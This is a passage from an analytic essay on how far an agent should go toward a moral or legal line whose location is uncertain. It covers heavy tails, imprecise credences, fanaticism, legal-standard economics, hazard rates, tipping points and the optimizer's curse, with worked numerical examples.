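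In the base example, if *K* is 10,000, an agent who assumes a bell curve when Student's *t* is right loses 15 units of expected value compared with the best choice. An agent who makes the opposite mistake loses 12, so neither assumption is clearly the cautious one. If *K* is 1,000,000, the losses are about 2,000 units for wrongly assuming a bell curve and about 52 for wrongly assuming Student's *t*, so at high stakes the agent should lean towards the heavy-tailed Student's *t*.

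She might average the two distributions, weighting each by her credence in it. The heavy tail then dominates at high stakes, even if she thinks it unlikely, because the bell curve contributes almost nothing that far out. When *K* is 1,000,000, a credence of about 5% in Student's *t* is enough to keep her at zero.

*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in defence of imprecise credences, argues that she need not settle on a credence of 5% rather than 2% or 10%. Its main example is someone trying to work out whether a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. After a lot of thought, this person finds that the evidence favours neither answer, but doesn't find the two equally likely either. The essay recommends representing this state of mind with a set of probability distributions. The person suspends judgement among them, rather than treating them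 as a margin of error around a correct figure that more thought would reveal.

The natural decision rule for this is maximality, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Suppose the agent's set contains the bell curve and Student's *t*, and *K* is 10,000. Expected utility is highest if she stops at 65 under the bell curve and at 51 under Student's *t*. Between those points, going further is better under the bell curve and worse under Student's *t*, so the rule permits her to stop anywhere from 51 to 65. When *K* is 1,000,000, it permits anything from doing nothing to going as far as 54.

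The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three responses to this kind of imprecision. One is that it is indeterminate what the agent ought to do. Another is permissive, like maximality, and risks allowing almost anything. The third, ambiguity aversion, gives definite answers by treating imprecision as a reason for caution. In its simplest form, the agent judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Which distribution that is depends on *K*. At a *K* of 10,000 it is the heavy-tailed Student's *t*, and she stops at 51. At a *K* of 100 it is the bell curve, and she stops at 83.

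The essay suggests using other moral considerations, such as constraints against certain kinds of act, to choose among the options that maximality leaves open. That works less well here because the calculation already includes the wrongness of crossing the line under each distribution, so using it to break the tie would count it twice.

Minimising regret is a more promising candidate, which the essay mentions as an open question. The agent chooses the position where her largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. With a *K* of 10,000, she would stop near 59, where she would be at most about 4 units worse off than with the best choice, whichever distribution is right.

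All these rules depend on which distributions the set contains. Adding one with heavier tails than Student's *t* would extend the permitted range downwards. The essay concedes that any exact boundary for the set is arbitrary, but argues that choosing a boundary is less arbitrary than choosing a single distribution. That seems right, though at high stakes how the agent acts may depend mostly on the heaviest-tailed distribution she includes.

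### Small chances of enormous wrongs

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous wrong can outweigh a certain benefit. More precisely, for any benefit and any probability, however small, there is some finite wrong so bad that it is worth giving up the benefit to avoid that chance of it. An agent who weighs expected wrongness is committed to this view if there is no limit to how bad a wrong can be, even when she is sure of her distribution.

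With a bell curve, the commitment is fairly easy to accept. At 50, the chance of having crossed is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a wrong of size 174 million would outweigh all 50 units of benefit. But the agent can keep most of that benefit by moving back another 6 units, to 44, where the chance is so much smaller that acting is clearly worthwhile again. Fanaticism becomes demanding when the tail is heavy, because retreating no longer reduces the risk fast enough.

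One way to resist is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But an agent who ignores each possible cutoff separately can end up ignoring the whole line, as with Doris's missile. A better version, tail discounting, is to ignore the most extreme outcomes up to some total probability. Suppose the agent has Student's *t* distribution, faces a *K* of 1,000,000 and ignores the worst one-thousandth of the possibilities. She goes to 41 instead of doing nothing, and stops there because the chance of having crossed has reached one in a thousand and the next unit would add about 50 units of expected wrongness. She would stop in the same place if *K* were ten times as large. In effect she has adopted a probability cap of 0.1%, and by her own unadjusted credences she is accepting 1,000 units of expected wrongness for 41 units of benefit.

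The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that ignored probabilities accumulate. If the agent's policy were to ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk of crossing a line, and she acted near a thousand independent lines, she would have a 63% chance of crossing at least one.

Another way to resist is to put a ceiling on how bad a wrong can be. If no wrong counts for more than 10,000, an agent whose uncertainty follows Student's *t* distribution never has to stay more than about 49 units back. But wrongs done to different people don't seem to matter less as they add up, just as saving a third life doesn't matter less because the agent has already saved two. A ceiling also encourages recklessness in anyone close to it, because someone who had already done wrongs worth 9,990 could add at most 10 by crossing another line.

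There is also a direct argument for letting tiny chances count. Suppose we can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a billion, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. The second option seems better, because each person has the same chance of benefiting and would get more. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain benefit to one person for a tiny chance of a vast total benefit.

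Under fanaticism, however, an option can be worse than every one of its possible outcomes. If wrongness grows as the cube of the distance past the cutoff, then under Student's *t* the expected wrongness of acting is infinite at every position, although the wrong she would actually commit is always finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, agents who rank options this way sometimes pay to avoid information and make series of choices certain to turn out worse than an available alternative.

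Neither side has clearly won the dispute, but it matters for the hidden line only when the agent gives real credence to a heavy tail and thinks crossing could be enormously wrong.

### When the line becomes harder to place

So far the standard deviation has stayed at 10. Under a flat penalty, an agent who is less sure where the line is should stay further from it, but only up to a point.

Suppose *K* is 100, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 100, and the scale ends at 130.

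| Standard deviation | Safety distance | Chance of having crossed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 97.0 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 2.1% | 87.7 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 78.6 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 12.0% | 64.5 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 22.5% | 54.8 |
| 35 | 17.9 | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| 40 | none (goes to 130) | 77.3% | 52.7 |

At first, more doubt pushes the agent back, because she must take seriously cutoffs that she could once dismiss. But her credences always add up to 100%, so spreading them over a longer stretch leaves less in each unit. Eventually, as with a very small penalty, no single unit is risky enough to stop her. This happens because stopping one unit earlier now reduces her risk by less, not because she has become more confident that going on is permissible.

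Differentiating the formula for *d* shows that the distance is greatest when *σ* = *K* / (*b*√(2πe)), or about 0.24*K*/*b*, where *d* equals *σ*. With a *K* of 100, this maximum occurs at a standard deviation of 24. With a *K* of 1,000, it occurs at 242, far wider than the scale in the example. So when crossing is a serious wrong, more doubt about the line almost always calls for more distance.

### If a slight crossing is only slightly wrong

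All of this assumes that going one unit past the cutoff is as bad as going fifty. Suppose instead that the penalty is graduated, starting at zero and rising by *k* for each unit past the cutoff. The next unit then adds *k* to the wrong if the agent is already over the line, and nothing if she isn't. Its expected cost is *k*·*F*(*x*), and she stops where

*F*(*x*) = *b*/*k*.

The added risk of going one unit further depends on the chance that this unit crosses the line if the penalty is flat, but on the chance that she has already crossed it if the penalty is graduated.

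| Slope *k* | Chance of crossing at the stopping point | Bell curve | Laplace | Student's *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12.8 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 23.3 | 27.7 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30.9 | 43.9 | 59.0 |

The agent behaves as if she had a probability cap of *b*/*k*. The cap now has a basis rather than being a figure someone chose, but it will not satisfy an absolutist, because it loosens as benefits grow. With a slope of 100, raising the value of each unit from 1 to 3 raises the allowed chance of crossing from 1% to 3%.

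A graduated penalty also removes two oddities of a flat one. With a bell curve, the safety distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so more doubt always means more distance if *k* is more than twice *b*. If *k* is greater than *b*, an agent who has gone too far never reaches a stretch where going further becomes worthwhile again, because *F* never falls.

### Calfee and Craswell on uncertain legal standards

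Many real penalties jump at the line and keep rising beyond it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed how such penalties affect people who don't know where a court will draw the line. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway gains by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and a court will later decide how much risk was reasonable.

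Let *x* be the level of risky activity, *H*(*x*) the harm it does to others, and *C* the highest level the court will allow. The best level for society, *x**, is where one more unit of activity benefits the railway as much as it harms others. If the railway knew that *C* equaled *x**, it would stop exactly there. Calfee and Craswell ask what happens when the railway knows only the distribution of *C*.

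Under full damages, a railway that exceeds the standard pays for all the harm it has done, *H*(*x*). Its expected payment is *F*(*x*)·*H*(*x*). At *x**, the gain from going slightly further has the same sign as

(1 − *F*)·*H*′ − *f*·*H*,

where *H*′ is the harm done by one more unit. The first term reflects the chance that the court will find the railway within the standard, in which case the extra harm costs it nothing. This encourages it to go too far. The second reflects the added chance of becoming liable for everything, which encourages it to hold back. Either can be larger, so full damages can lead to overcompliance or undercompliance.

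Under incremental damages, a violator pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, *H*(*x*) − *H*(*C*). Because this penalty is graduated, a slight violation costs almost nothing. The second term therefore disappears and only the temptation to go too far remains, which leads only to undercompliance.

To see how large these effects are, suppose each unit does 1 unit of harm, and the benefit of a further unit falls steadily from 2 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at 100, so *x** is 100. Suppose also that the railway's beliefs about *C* follow a bell curve centred on 100.

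| Standard deviation | Stops at, full damages | Stops at, incremental damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 102 |
| 10 | 85 | 112 |
| 20 | 81 | 118 |
| 40 | 85 | 126 |
| 80 | 100 | 134 |
| 100 | 106 | 136 |

The court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient in every row, but the effects of the two errors don't cancel. Under full damages, a little uncertainty makes the railway too cautious, and a lot makes it too bold.

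The last column also matters for the moral case. A graduated penalty that only matches the extra harm gives an agent no reason to keep a safety distance, and under that penalty the railway goes past the centre. A moral agent stays back only if the wrong of going further over the line outweighs the benefit by a good margin.

Calfee and Craswell then look for penalties that would bring the railway back to *x**. Incremental damages do this if the court multiplies them by 1/*F*(*x**), which is 2 in this example. Multiplying damages this way is the traditional advice for penalties that offenders sometimes escape. But under full damages with a standard deviation of 10, the right multiplier is about 0.22, so the court should cut the damages by more than three-quarters. It could instead keep the slope and reduce the jump at the line from 100 to about 12.5.

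For a constant fine, the equivalent of a flat penalty, the best size is

*K** = *H*′(*x**) / *f*(*x**),

the marginal harm divided by the marginal probability of punishment. The traditional advice would divide total harm by the total probability, giving 100/0.5 = 200. The formula gives about 25. The two agree only when the choice is all or nothing, as with committing a murder or not committing one.

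The formula finds a point where the next small step isn't worth taking, which may not be the best point overall. In the example, a railway at 100 that faces a fine of 25 could continue to 200, gaining 50 units of benefit for only 12.5 more in expected fines. A court could prevent this by announcing a more lenient standard, centred on 120, with a fine of about 185. The railway would then stop at 100, on the rising side of the curve. The agent in the base example also stays in place because the penalty is serious and the centre is some way beyond the desired stopping point.

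### Who is worse off when the line is less certain

Calfee and Craswell ask how uncertainty changes behaviour, while Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, ask whether it leaves people better or worse off. Their example is a livestock farm that must avoid being a "significant contributor" of pollution without knowing what the regulator will count as significant. They show that if sanctions rise with the size of the violation, a wider spread of possible standards with the same average always makes the farm worse off, even if it is indifferent to risk. This is because the farm pays more when the standard turns out much stricter than expected, but gains nothing from having complied by a wide margin when it turns out much more lenient.

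Under a flat penalty, spreading out the uncertainty can either raise or lower expected wrongness. Suppose an agent stops at 73 and has a credence of 2% that the cutoff is at 65. She then splits that credence equally between 55 and 75, which keeps the average the same. Her chance of having crossed falls by one percentage point, because 75 is ahead of her. With a flat penalty of 1,000, this lowers her expected wrongness by 10. With a graduated penalty of slope 100, the expected wrongness from these possibilities rises from 16 to 18, because a cutoff at 55 would put her 18 past the line instead of 8.

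In their model, uncertainty about the size of the sanction doesn't change behavior as long as the average sanction stays the same. The same is true of a moral agent who averages over her doubts about *K*. If she thinks 500 and 1,500 are equally likely, she stops where she would if she were sure *K* was 1,000. But uncertainty about where the line is can change where she stops, even if the line's average position stays the same.

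Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three-quarters said yes. The result fits their model but is weak evidence for it, since firms might also want clarity because they dislike risk or because it makes planning easier.

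Uncertainty can still be useful to society. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue that a known standard makes people with very different costs bunch at the same point, while an uncertain one lets those who would lose more by holding back go further. In the base example, the agent stops 27 units short of the centre, but an agent who gains 10 from each unit stops only 17 short. Both would go exactly to a known cutoff. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that people reasonably use their own circumstances as evidence of what the law requires. Someone who finds it easy to take care will suspect that most people do, and so expect a stricter standard. The benefit and the credence distribution may therefore be linked, although the calculation treats them as separate.

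### How people behave under vague rules

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested Calfee and Craswell's predictions in a laboratory by varying how unpredictable a threshold was. As the threshold became more variable, participants first chose levels below the optimum and then levels above it, as in the full-damages column. But they were overcautious only when variability was low, and even minimal variability made individual choices erratic, whereas a person following the formula would consistently respond to slight uncertainty by stepping back slightly.

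*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) studied vague rules without sanctions. Participants moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They began with 20 points, worth £1, and lost one each second. The stated rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. When the light went straight from red to green, 58% waited. When it turned yellow after 9 seconds, only 39% waited for green, although leaving on yellow saved just three points, or 15 pence. The share who left on red didn't change, so the whole difference came from people who left on yellow.

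Seeing another participant leave after 9 seconds also reduced compliance to 39%, even without a yellow light. Combining the two did not reduce it further. Molleman and colleagues conclude that many people follow a rule until they find an excuse not to.

This is only indirect evidence about hidden cutoffs, because the participants knew the rule and the sequence of lights. Any doubt they had was about whether leaving on yellow counted as breaking the rule. But in a follow-up study with 1,606 people, the yellow light also weakened disapproval of leaving early. In the model, *K* stays the same however vague the line becomes. If vagueness also makes crossing seem less wrong, people will stop closer to the line than their credences about its position justify.

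## Whether crossing the line shows itself

*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forest that turns into savanna after losing too much to fire and grazing. Anyone can see when that has happened. But a doctor who draws one millilitre too many, like the agent in the base example, can't tell that she has crossed the line, because the patient looks the same on either side of it.

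Some lines fall between these two. Calfee and Craswell's railway learns whether it broke the standard only when a court rules, possibly years later. How soon an agent learns that she has crossed a line, if she ever does, affects where she should stop and what she can conclude from having got this far.

### An alarm at the line

Suppose an alarm sounds the moment the agent crosses, and the benefits end there. If she is at *x* and has heard nothing, the cutoff must be further on. That rules out a share *F*(*x*) of her original credence, and the remaining 1 − *F*(*x*) has to be scaled up so that it adds to 100% again. The density just ahead of her is then

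*h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / (1 − *F*(*x*)),

which statisticians call the hazard rate. A small step of length *δ* brings a benefit of *bδ* and a chance of about *h*(*x*)·*δ* of incurring the penalty *K*. She goes on while the benefit is larger and stops where

*b* = *K*·*h*(*x*).

She gets the same answer if she plans the whole journey before setting out. She collects the benefit at a position *t* only if the alarm hasn't sounded by then, which has probability 1 − *F*(*t*). A plan to go as far as *x* is therefore worth

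∫₀ˣ *b*(1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t* − *K*·*F*(*x*).

This stops growing where *b*(1 − *F*(*x*)) = *K*·*f*(*x*), which is the same condition. At a silent cutoff she collects the benefit of every unit whether or not she has crossed, so the factor 1 − *F*(*x*) drops out and the condition is again *b* = *K*·*f*(*x*).

The table compares the two costs in the base example, where *K* is 1,000.

| Position | Cost of one more unit, silent cutoff (*K*·*f*) | Cost of one more unit, no alarm so far (*K*·*h*) |
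|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 90 | 24.2 | 28.8 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 79.8 |
| 110 | 24.2 | 152.5 |
| 120 | 5.4 | 237.3 |
| 130 | 0.4 | 328.3 |

With a benefit of 1 per unit, both agents stop near 73, within about a hundredth of a unit of each other, because they think the line is very unlikely to be below that point. The alarm matters more further up. At 130, an agent without an alarm has almost certainly crossed the line, but if she has an alarm and it hasn't sounded, the line is still ahead and probably very close.

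The alarm also matters when the penalty is small. A *K* of 20 is too small to stop the agent at a silent cutoff, but with an alarm she stops near 95. Although the alarm gives her more information, it makes her more cautious because it cuts off the benefits she would otherwise keep collecting after crossing.

*K* should also include whatever the agent would have gained from other activities that the alarm ends. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows how much the loss of future gains can matter even when the agent knows exactly where the edge is. In one case, the agent can either move 1 unit away from ruin for certain or take a gamble that gains 24 units with probability 65% and otherwise loses 30. The gamble gains 5.1 units on average, but the best policy is to refuse it in the 30 positions nearest the edge, because a loss there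 would end a promising future. When both options lose ground on average, the best policy near the edge is to gamble. So an agent with poor prospects has less reason to stay back from a line that would end them.

### Rising, constant and falling hazard

Whether the hazard rate rises depends on the distribution. Among those compared earlier, it always rises for the bell curve, is constant beyond the centre for the Laplace distribution, and eventually falls for Student's *t*.

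If the hazard rises, each step that sets off no alarm leaves the next one more likely to cross the line, so once the agent has reason to stop, she never gets a reason to start again. If the hazard is constant, how far she has gone is no evidence of how much further she can go, so if one step is worthwhile, the next is too, until the alarm sounds.

If the hazard falls with distance, an agent who has gone far without an alarm may have reason to continue. Suppose the agent in the base example gives a credence of 20% to there being no line at all and spreads the other 80% along the bell curve. At 110 with no alarm, another unit adds about 59 to the expected wrongness, so she should stop. But if she has somehow reached 130 without an alarm, her credence that there is no line has risen to 99.5%, and another unit adds only 1.8. By 140 it adds about 0.05 and is clearly worth taking. She is then right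 to continue, even though she would have been wrong to set out for 140 from 74.

The economist Murray Kemp first studied this kind of problem in 1976, using the example of a person eating a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for a resource such as an oil field. The eater wants to spread her consumption over time, but doesn't know how much is left until it runs out. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, restated the problem using the hazard rate. If the cake could be any size, then after a possible opening phase the eater should eat less and less over time if the hazard rate is rising, and more and more if it is falling. If the hazard rate is constant, she should eat at the same rate forever, a result Kumar credits to Glenn Loury and Richard Gilbert.

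Kumar considers a falling hazard unrealistic for a resource that is certain to run out, since the chance of exhaustion should rise as more is used. That seems right for oil but less convincing for prohibitions, because someone can reasonably doubt whether an alleged line exists, and that doubt alone is enough to make the hazard fall.

### Ground already covered

In the 1990s the economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied the idea to environmental disasters that strike as soon as a stock, such as pollution, passes an unknown level. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) proves a version of Tsur and Zemel's result under weaker assumptions. The result uses two critical levels of the stock. The lower one is where *b* = *K*·*h*, with *K* now the damage from a catastrophe, and the upper one is the level the planner would choose if no catastrophe were possible. A planner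 who starts below the lower level should let the stock rise to it, one who starts above the upper level should bring the stock down, and one who starts in between should keep it where it is.

That last instruction depends on the alarm. A planner in the middle range has gone further than she should have chosen to, but the alarm has not sounded, so her present level is safe. Going back would give up benefits without making her any safer.

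Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's *Watch Your Step* (2014) brought this kind of learning into the economics of climate policy. Its planner learns about a tipping point by observing how the climate responds. Lemoine and Traeger found that the risk of tipping substantially raises the best carbon tax, according to Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2026).

In these models the stock moves only as the planner directs. Décamps and colleagues add random fluctuations. Their decision-maker draws on a reserve that rises and falls by chance, and if it drops to an unknown level it tips into a worse state, from which she can still extract something. She runs a risk, and learns something, only when the reserve reaches a new low. Her best policy therefore depends on the lowest level so far as well as the present one. When the reserve stands at its lowest level yet, Décamps and colleagues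 find three possibilities:

- She lets the reserve grow and extracts only what rises above a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the lowest level the reserve has reached.
- She extracts a lump at once, bringing the reserve down to a level she can calculate, and then follows the ceiling rule. She may tip the reserve on the way, but she would have wanted to extract at least that much after tipping anyway, so she has nothing to regret.
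- No best policy exists.

In the last case, she would like to extract a lump at once, but would want to stop if the reserve tipped partway down. In the worse state, what remains is worth more left in place. A single jump gives her no chance to stop, so she can instead extract very quickly but continuously, and stop when the reserve tips. Going faster is better because she waits less for the benefits, but going infinitely fast would be a jump again, so she can get as close as she likes to the highest possible value but never reach it.

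This way of finding the line works because she notices the tipping immediately and a small overshoot does less harm than a large one.

### Why creeping forward may teach nothing useful

If a small overshoot is as bad as a large one, even a clear alarm may give the agent no reason to start low and work up. Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, consider a website that sends newsletters. More emails bring more revenue, but each user has a fixed tolerance that the site doesn't know, and a user who gets more than that in any period unsubscribes for ever. The obvious plan is to begin with a few emails and add more while the user stays. Johari and Schmit prove that the best plan is to send the same number in every period, namely the *x* that maximises

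*r*(*x*)·(1 − *F*(*x*)),

where *r*(*x*) is the revenue from *x* emails in one period and 1 − *F*(*x*) is the chance that the user tolerates them.

To see why, suppose the best plan sent 3 emails this week and 5 next week, and the alternative sent 5 in both weeks. A user who can't tolerate 3 leaves immediately under either plan. For everyone else, 5 is already the best number under the first plan once the site knows they tolerate 3. So the site should send 5 this week as well. Waiting a week would only postpone the same risk and lose some revenue. Neither the argument nor the best number depends on how much the site values later revenue.

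This result depends on tolerance being fixed and on users leaving for good. If tolerance varies randomly from week to week, the best plan generally increases over time, although a constant plan does nearly as well when the variation is very small or very large. If an annoyed user sometimes stays, the site can learn from its mistake and apply the lesson. Its best policy is to experiment until it is confident enough, then settle on a fixed number.

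### The balloon task

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Carl Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002, is a laboratory version of this problem. A participant inflates a balloon on a screen by clicking a pump. In the original experiment, each pump added 5 cents to a temporary account. The participant could bank the money at any time and move on to a new balloon, but lost it if the balloon burst first. Participants knew that a balloon might burst on the first pump or last until it filled the screen, but they didn't know the probabilities.

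For the standard balloon, the bursting point is equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128. The chance that the balloon survives *n* pumps is (128 − *n*)/128, so a plan to stop after *n* pumps earns, on average, the value of

*n*(128 − *n*)/128

pumps. This is highest at 64, where it equals 32 pumps, or $1.60. It is Johari and Schmit's formula with revenue proportional to *x*.

Calculating the hazard one pump at a time gives the same answer. After 63 safe pumps, 65 possible bursting points are left, so the next pump succeeds with probability 64/65 and raises the average holding from 63 pumps to about 63.02. After 64 safe pumps, another pump would lower the average from 64 to about 63.98. Both the hazard and the amount a burst would destroy rise with every pump.

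People usually stop at around 30 pumps, less than half the best number. A plan to stop at 30 still earns about 23 pumps' worth on average, or 72% of the maximum. The usual score makes people look more cautious than they are, because it leaves out balloons that burst, and a balloon was more likely to burst when the participant meant to pump it further.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is a mistake. Stopping at 64 is best for someone who knows the bursting point is equally likely to be anywhere up to 128, but the participants didn't know that. A person who thought most balloons would burst by 60 would do well to stop at 30. The task shows how people behave when crossing the line is unmistakable and they get a fresh balloon afterwards, which is very different from the doctor's situation.

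### When the alarm is late

People can also learn that they have crossed a cutoff only after a delay. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the temperature at which a catastrophic melt becomes unavoidable, although nobody would know for a long time. In their model, a planner triggers a catastrophe by crossing an unknown threshold, but the catastrophe arrives only after a random delay. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that she has already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived.

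Suppose an agent goes straight to 100 in the base example, where the chance of having crossed is 50%, and then stays there. The table shows how that chance changes if nothing happens.

| Average delay | Chance of having crossed after 10 quiet years | After 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 10 years | 27% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 48% | 38% |
| Infinite (silent cutoff) | 50% | 50% |

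The timing of earlier steps matters too. Guillouet and Martimort compare two histories that end at the same level. In one, the stock rose early and then stayed almost flat, so a catastrophe would probably have struck by now if the threshold were below the current level. In the other, most of the rise is recent, so survival so far is almost no evidence of safety.

Liski and Salanié's condition for stopping combines two losses from going further. If the planner hasn't crossed the line, one more unit might trigger a catastrophe, an expected loss of *K*·*h*. If she has, one more unit may make the coming catastrophe worse. The condition weights each loss by its probability and discounts both for the delay.

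The effect of a larger legacy depends on how much restraint would soften a catastrophe already on its way. If restraint would do little, a larger legacy makes the planner less cautious, because she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. In one simulated epidemic, where the danger is a collapse of the health system, she would stop at an infection level of 50 if she were sure she hadn't triggered the collapse, and at 110 if she were sure she had. If restraint would help, a larger legacy calls for a longer lockdown at the start. As time passes without a catastrophe and the legacy shrinks, she lets infections climb back to where they began.

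The condition also connects the noticed cutoff with the silent one. At a silent cutoff the legacy is simply *F*(*x*), however long the agent waits. A moral wrong happens at the moment of crossing, so there is no delay to discount. If crossing costs *K* at once and *k* for each further unit, the condition becomes

*b* = (1 − *F*(*x*))·*K*·*h*(*x*) + *F*(*x*)·*k* = *K*·*f*(*x*) + *k*·*F*(*x*).

This reduces to the earlier condition for a flat penalty when *k* is zero, and to the one for a graduated penalty when *K* is zero. The fatalism in Liski and Salanié's first case is thus the same effect that makes further steps under a flat penalty seem to add little expected wrongness once the agent has probably crossed the line.

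Guillouet and Martimort find this effect near the last place where the threshold could be. In their model, crossing is invisible but permanently raises the chance of a catastrophe. In their numerical illustration, an agent who wouldn't notice the crossing has, just before that last place, returned to the activity level she would choose if her actions had no effect on the risk, because she is almost sure she has already crossed. An agent who would notice cuts her activity there to about a tenth of that level.

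### Quiet progress at a silent cutoff

If an act looks the same whether or not it crosses the line, the absence of trouble is equally likely either way and should leave the agent's credences unchanged. The agent who gave 20% credence to there being no line still gives it 20% at 130, whereas a silent alarm would have raised that to 99.5%. A hospital that has drawn 600 ml from each of a thousand patients without incident has learned a good deal about fainting and recovery times, but nothing about whether 600 ml was too much to take, unless the line depends on those effects.

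Someone who takes the fact that nothing has gone wrong as evidence that she hasn't crossed the line won't necessarily go further than she should. She overestimates the danger of the next step, as the right-hand column of the first table shows, but she wrongly thinks her current position is safe. Suppose she has been acting at 110 and must choose where to act next. If she followed Tsur and Zemel's rule, she would see no reason to go back, since nothing has gone wrong. But the chance that an act at 110 is wrong is still 84%. With a penalty of 1,000, repeating it has an expected value of about −731, while an act at 73 has an expected value of about 69.5.

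The expected number of wrong acts is also higher when crossing a shared line gives no sign. For the hundred acts at position 82, it was 4. If the first crossing set off an alarm, the agent would stop after one wrong act, and the expected number would be 0.04.

Experience with other people doesn't help at a silent cutoff either. Johari and Schmit's website can estimate how tolerance varies by watching which users leave, and they give a method whose total shortfall grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of users. But the doctor never learns whether any patient's case crossed the cutoff, so she can't use past cases to check whether her 35% was too high or too low.

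She can still change her mind about where the line is. A comparison with a clearer case might persuade her, or an argument about what makes a large draw wrong. She can consider both before she draws any blood.

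## Why the chosen option is less safe than it looks

So far the agent has known where each act lies and has been unsure only about the line. Often people have to estimate the acts' positions too. Suppose a doctor needs 600 ml of blood from one of several volunteers. Whether that is too much depends on how much blood the person has, which she can only estimate from height and weight. She estimates how far inside the line the draw would be for each volunteer and picks the one for whom it looks safest. Even if her estimates are right on average, her estimate for the volunteer she picks will probably be too optimistic, because overestimating someone's blood volume makes her more likely to pick that person.

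### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019) goes through their simplest example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the values of three options, each worth zero, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Her errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so she expects that much from an option worth zero. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

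The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is really best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's. B's estimate is right on average, and B is worth at least as much as A, so on average A's estimate is at least as high as A's true value.

The disappointment is smaller when the options are far apart, because errors then rarely change their ranking. Smith and Winkler (2007) withdrew their original figures for this effect in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation. The table gives the original and corrected figures for three evenly spaced options.

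| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the true disappointment is more than twice the reported figure. An analyst who picks the best option 92% of the time should still expect to be disappointed by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

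Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and doesn't mean that the choice was bad. If the estimates are all equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet. But near a forbidden line, the doctor has to decide whether the safest volunteer is safe enough, as well as which one is safest. If she overestimates that volunteer's safety, she can end up going ahead when she should draw from nobody.

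### A hundred acts just past the line

Suppose an agent has 100 acts to choose from, all exactly one unit past the line. She estimates each act's distance from the line with an independent error whose standard deviation is one unit. Each act has about a 16% chance of looking permissible, so about 16 of the 100 will, and she will almost certainly find at least one.

The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 on average. The act that looks safest therefore appears to be about 1.5 units inside the line, but it is one unit past it, like all the others. If she takes that estimate at face value, she puts the chance of crossing at about 7%, although she is certain to cross.

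If she accepts only acts that appear to be at least one full unit inside the line, there is still a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will pass. She needs a larger distance, which depends on how many acts she has looked at. If an error stays below *v* with probability *F*(*v*), then *n* independent errors all stay below *v* with probability *F*(*v*)ⁿ. Setting *F*(*v*)ⁿ to 99% and solving for *v* gives a distance that leaves only a 1% chance that any act is overrated by more.

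| Number of acts | Average error of the act that looks safest, if all are equal | Distance needed for 99% protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Looking at a million acts instead of one adds only about 3.3 units to the distance. Kim and Jang get a similar result for the chance constraints described earlier. They can guarantee a limit on overruns for a set of candidate schedules at once, with a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

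The required distance grows this slowly only if the errors have light tails. If they instead follow Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the required distance is about 12.8 for 100 acts and about 276 for a million.

### Errors that all the acts share

The curse comes only from errors that differ from act to act. If the doctor is unsure what fraction of a person's blood is too much to take, that doubt applies equally to every volunteer. A mistake about it makes all of them look safer or all of them look less safe, so it doesn't make any one of them rank above the others.

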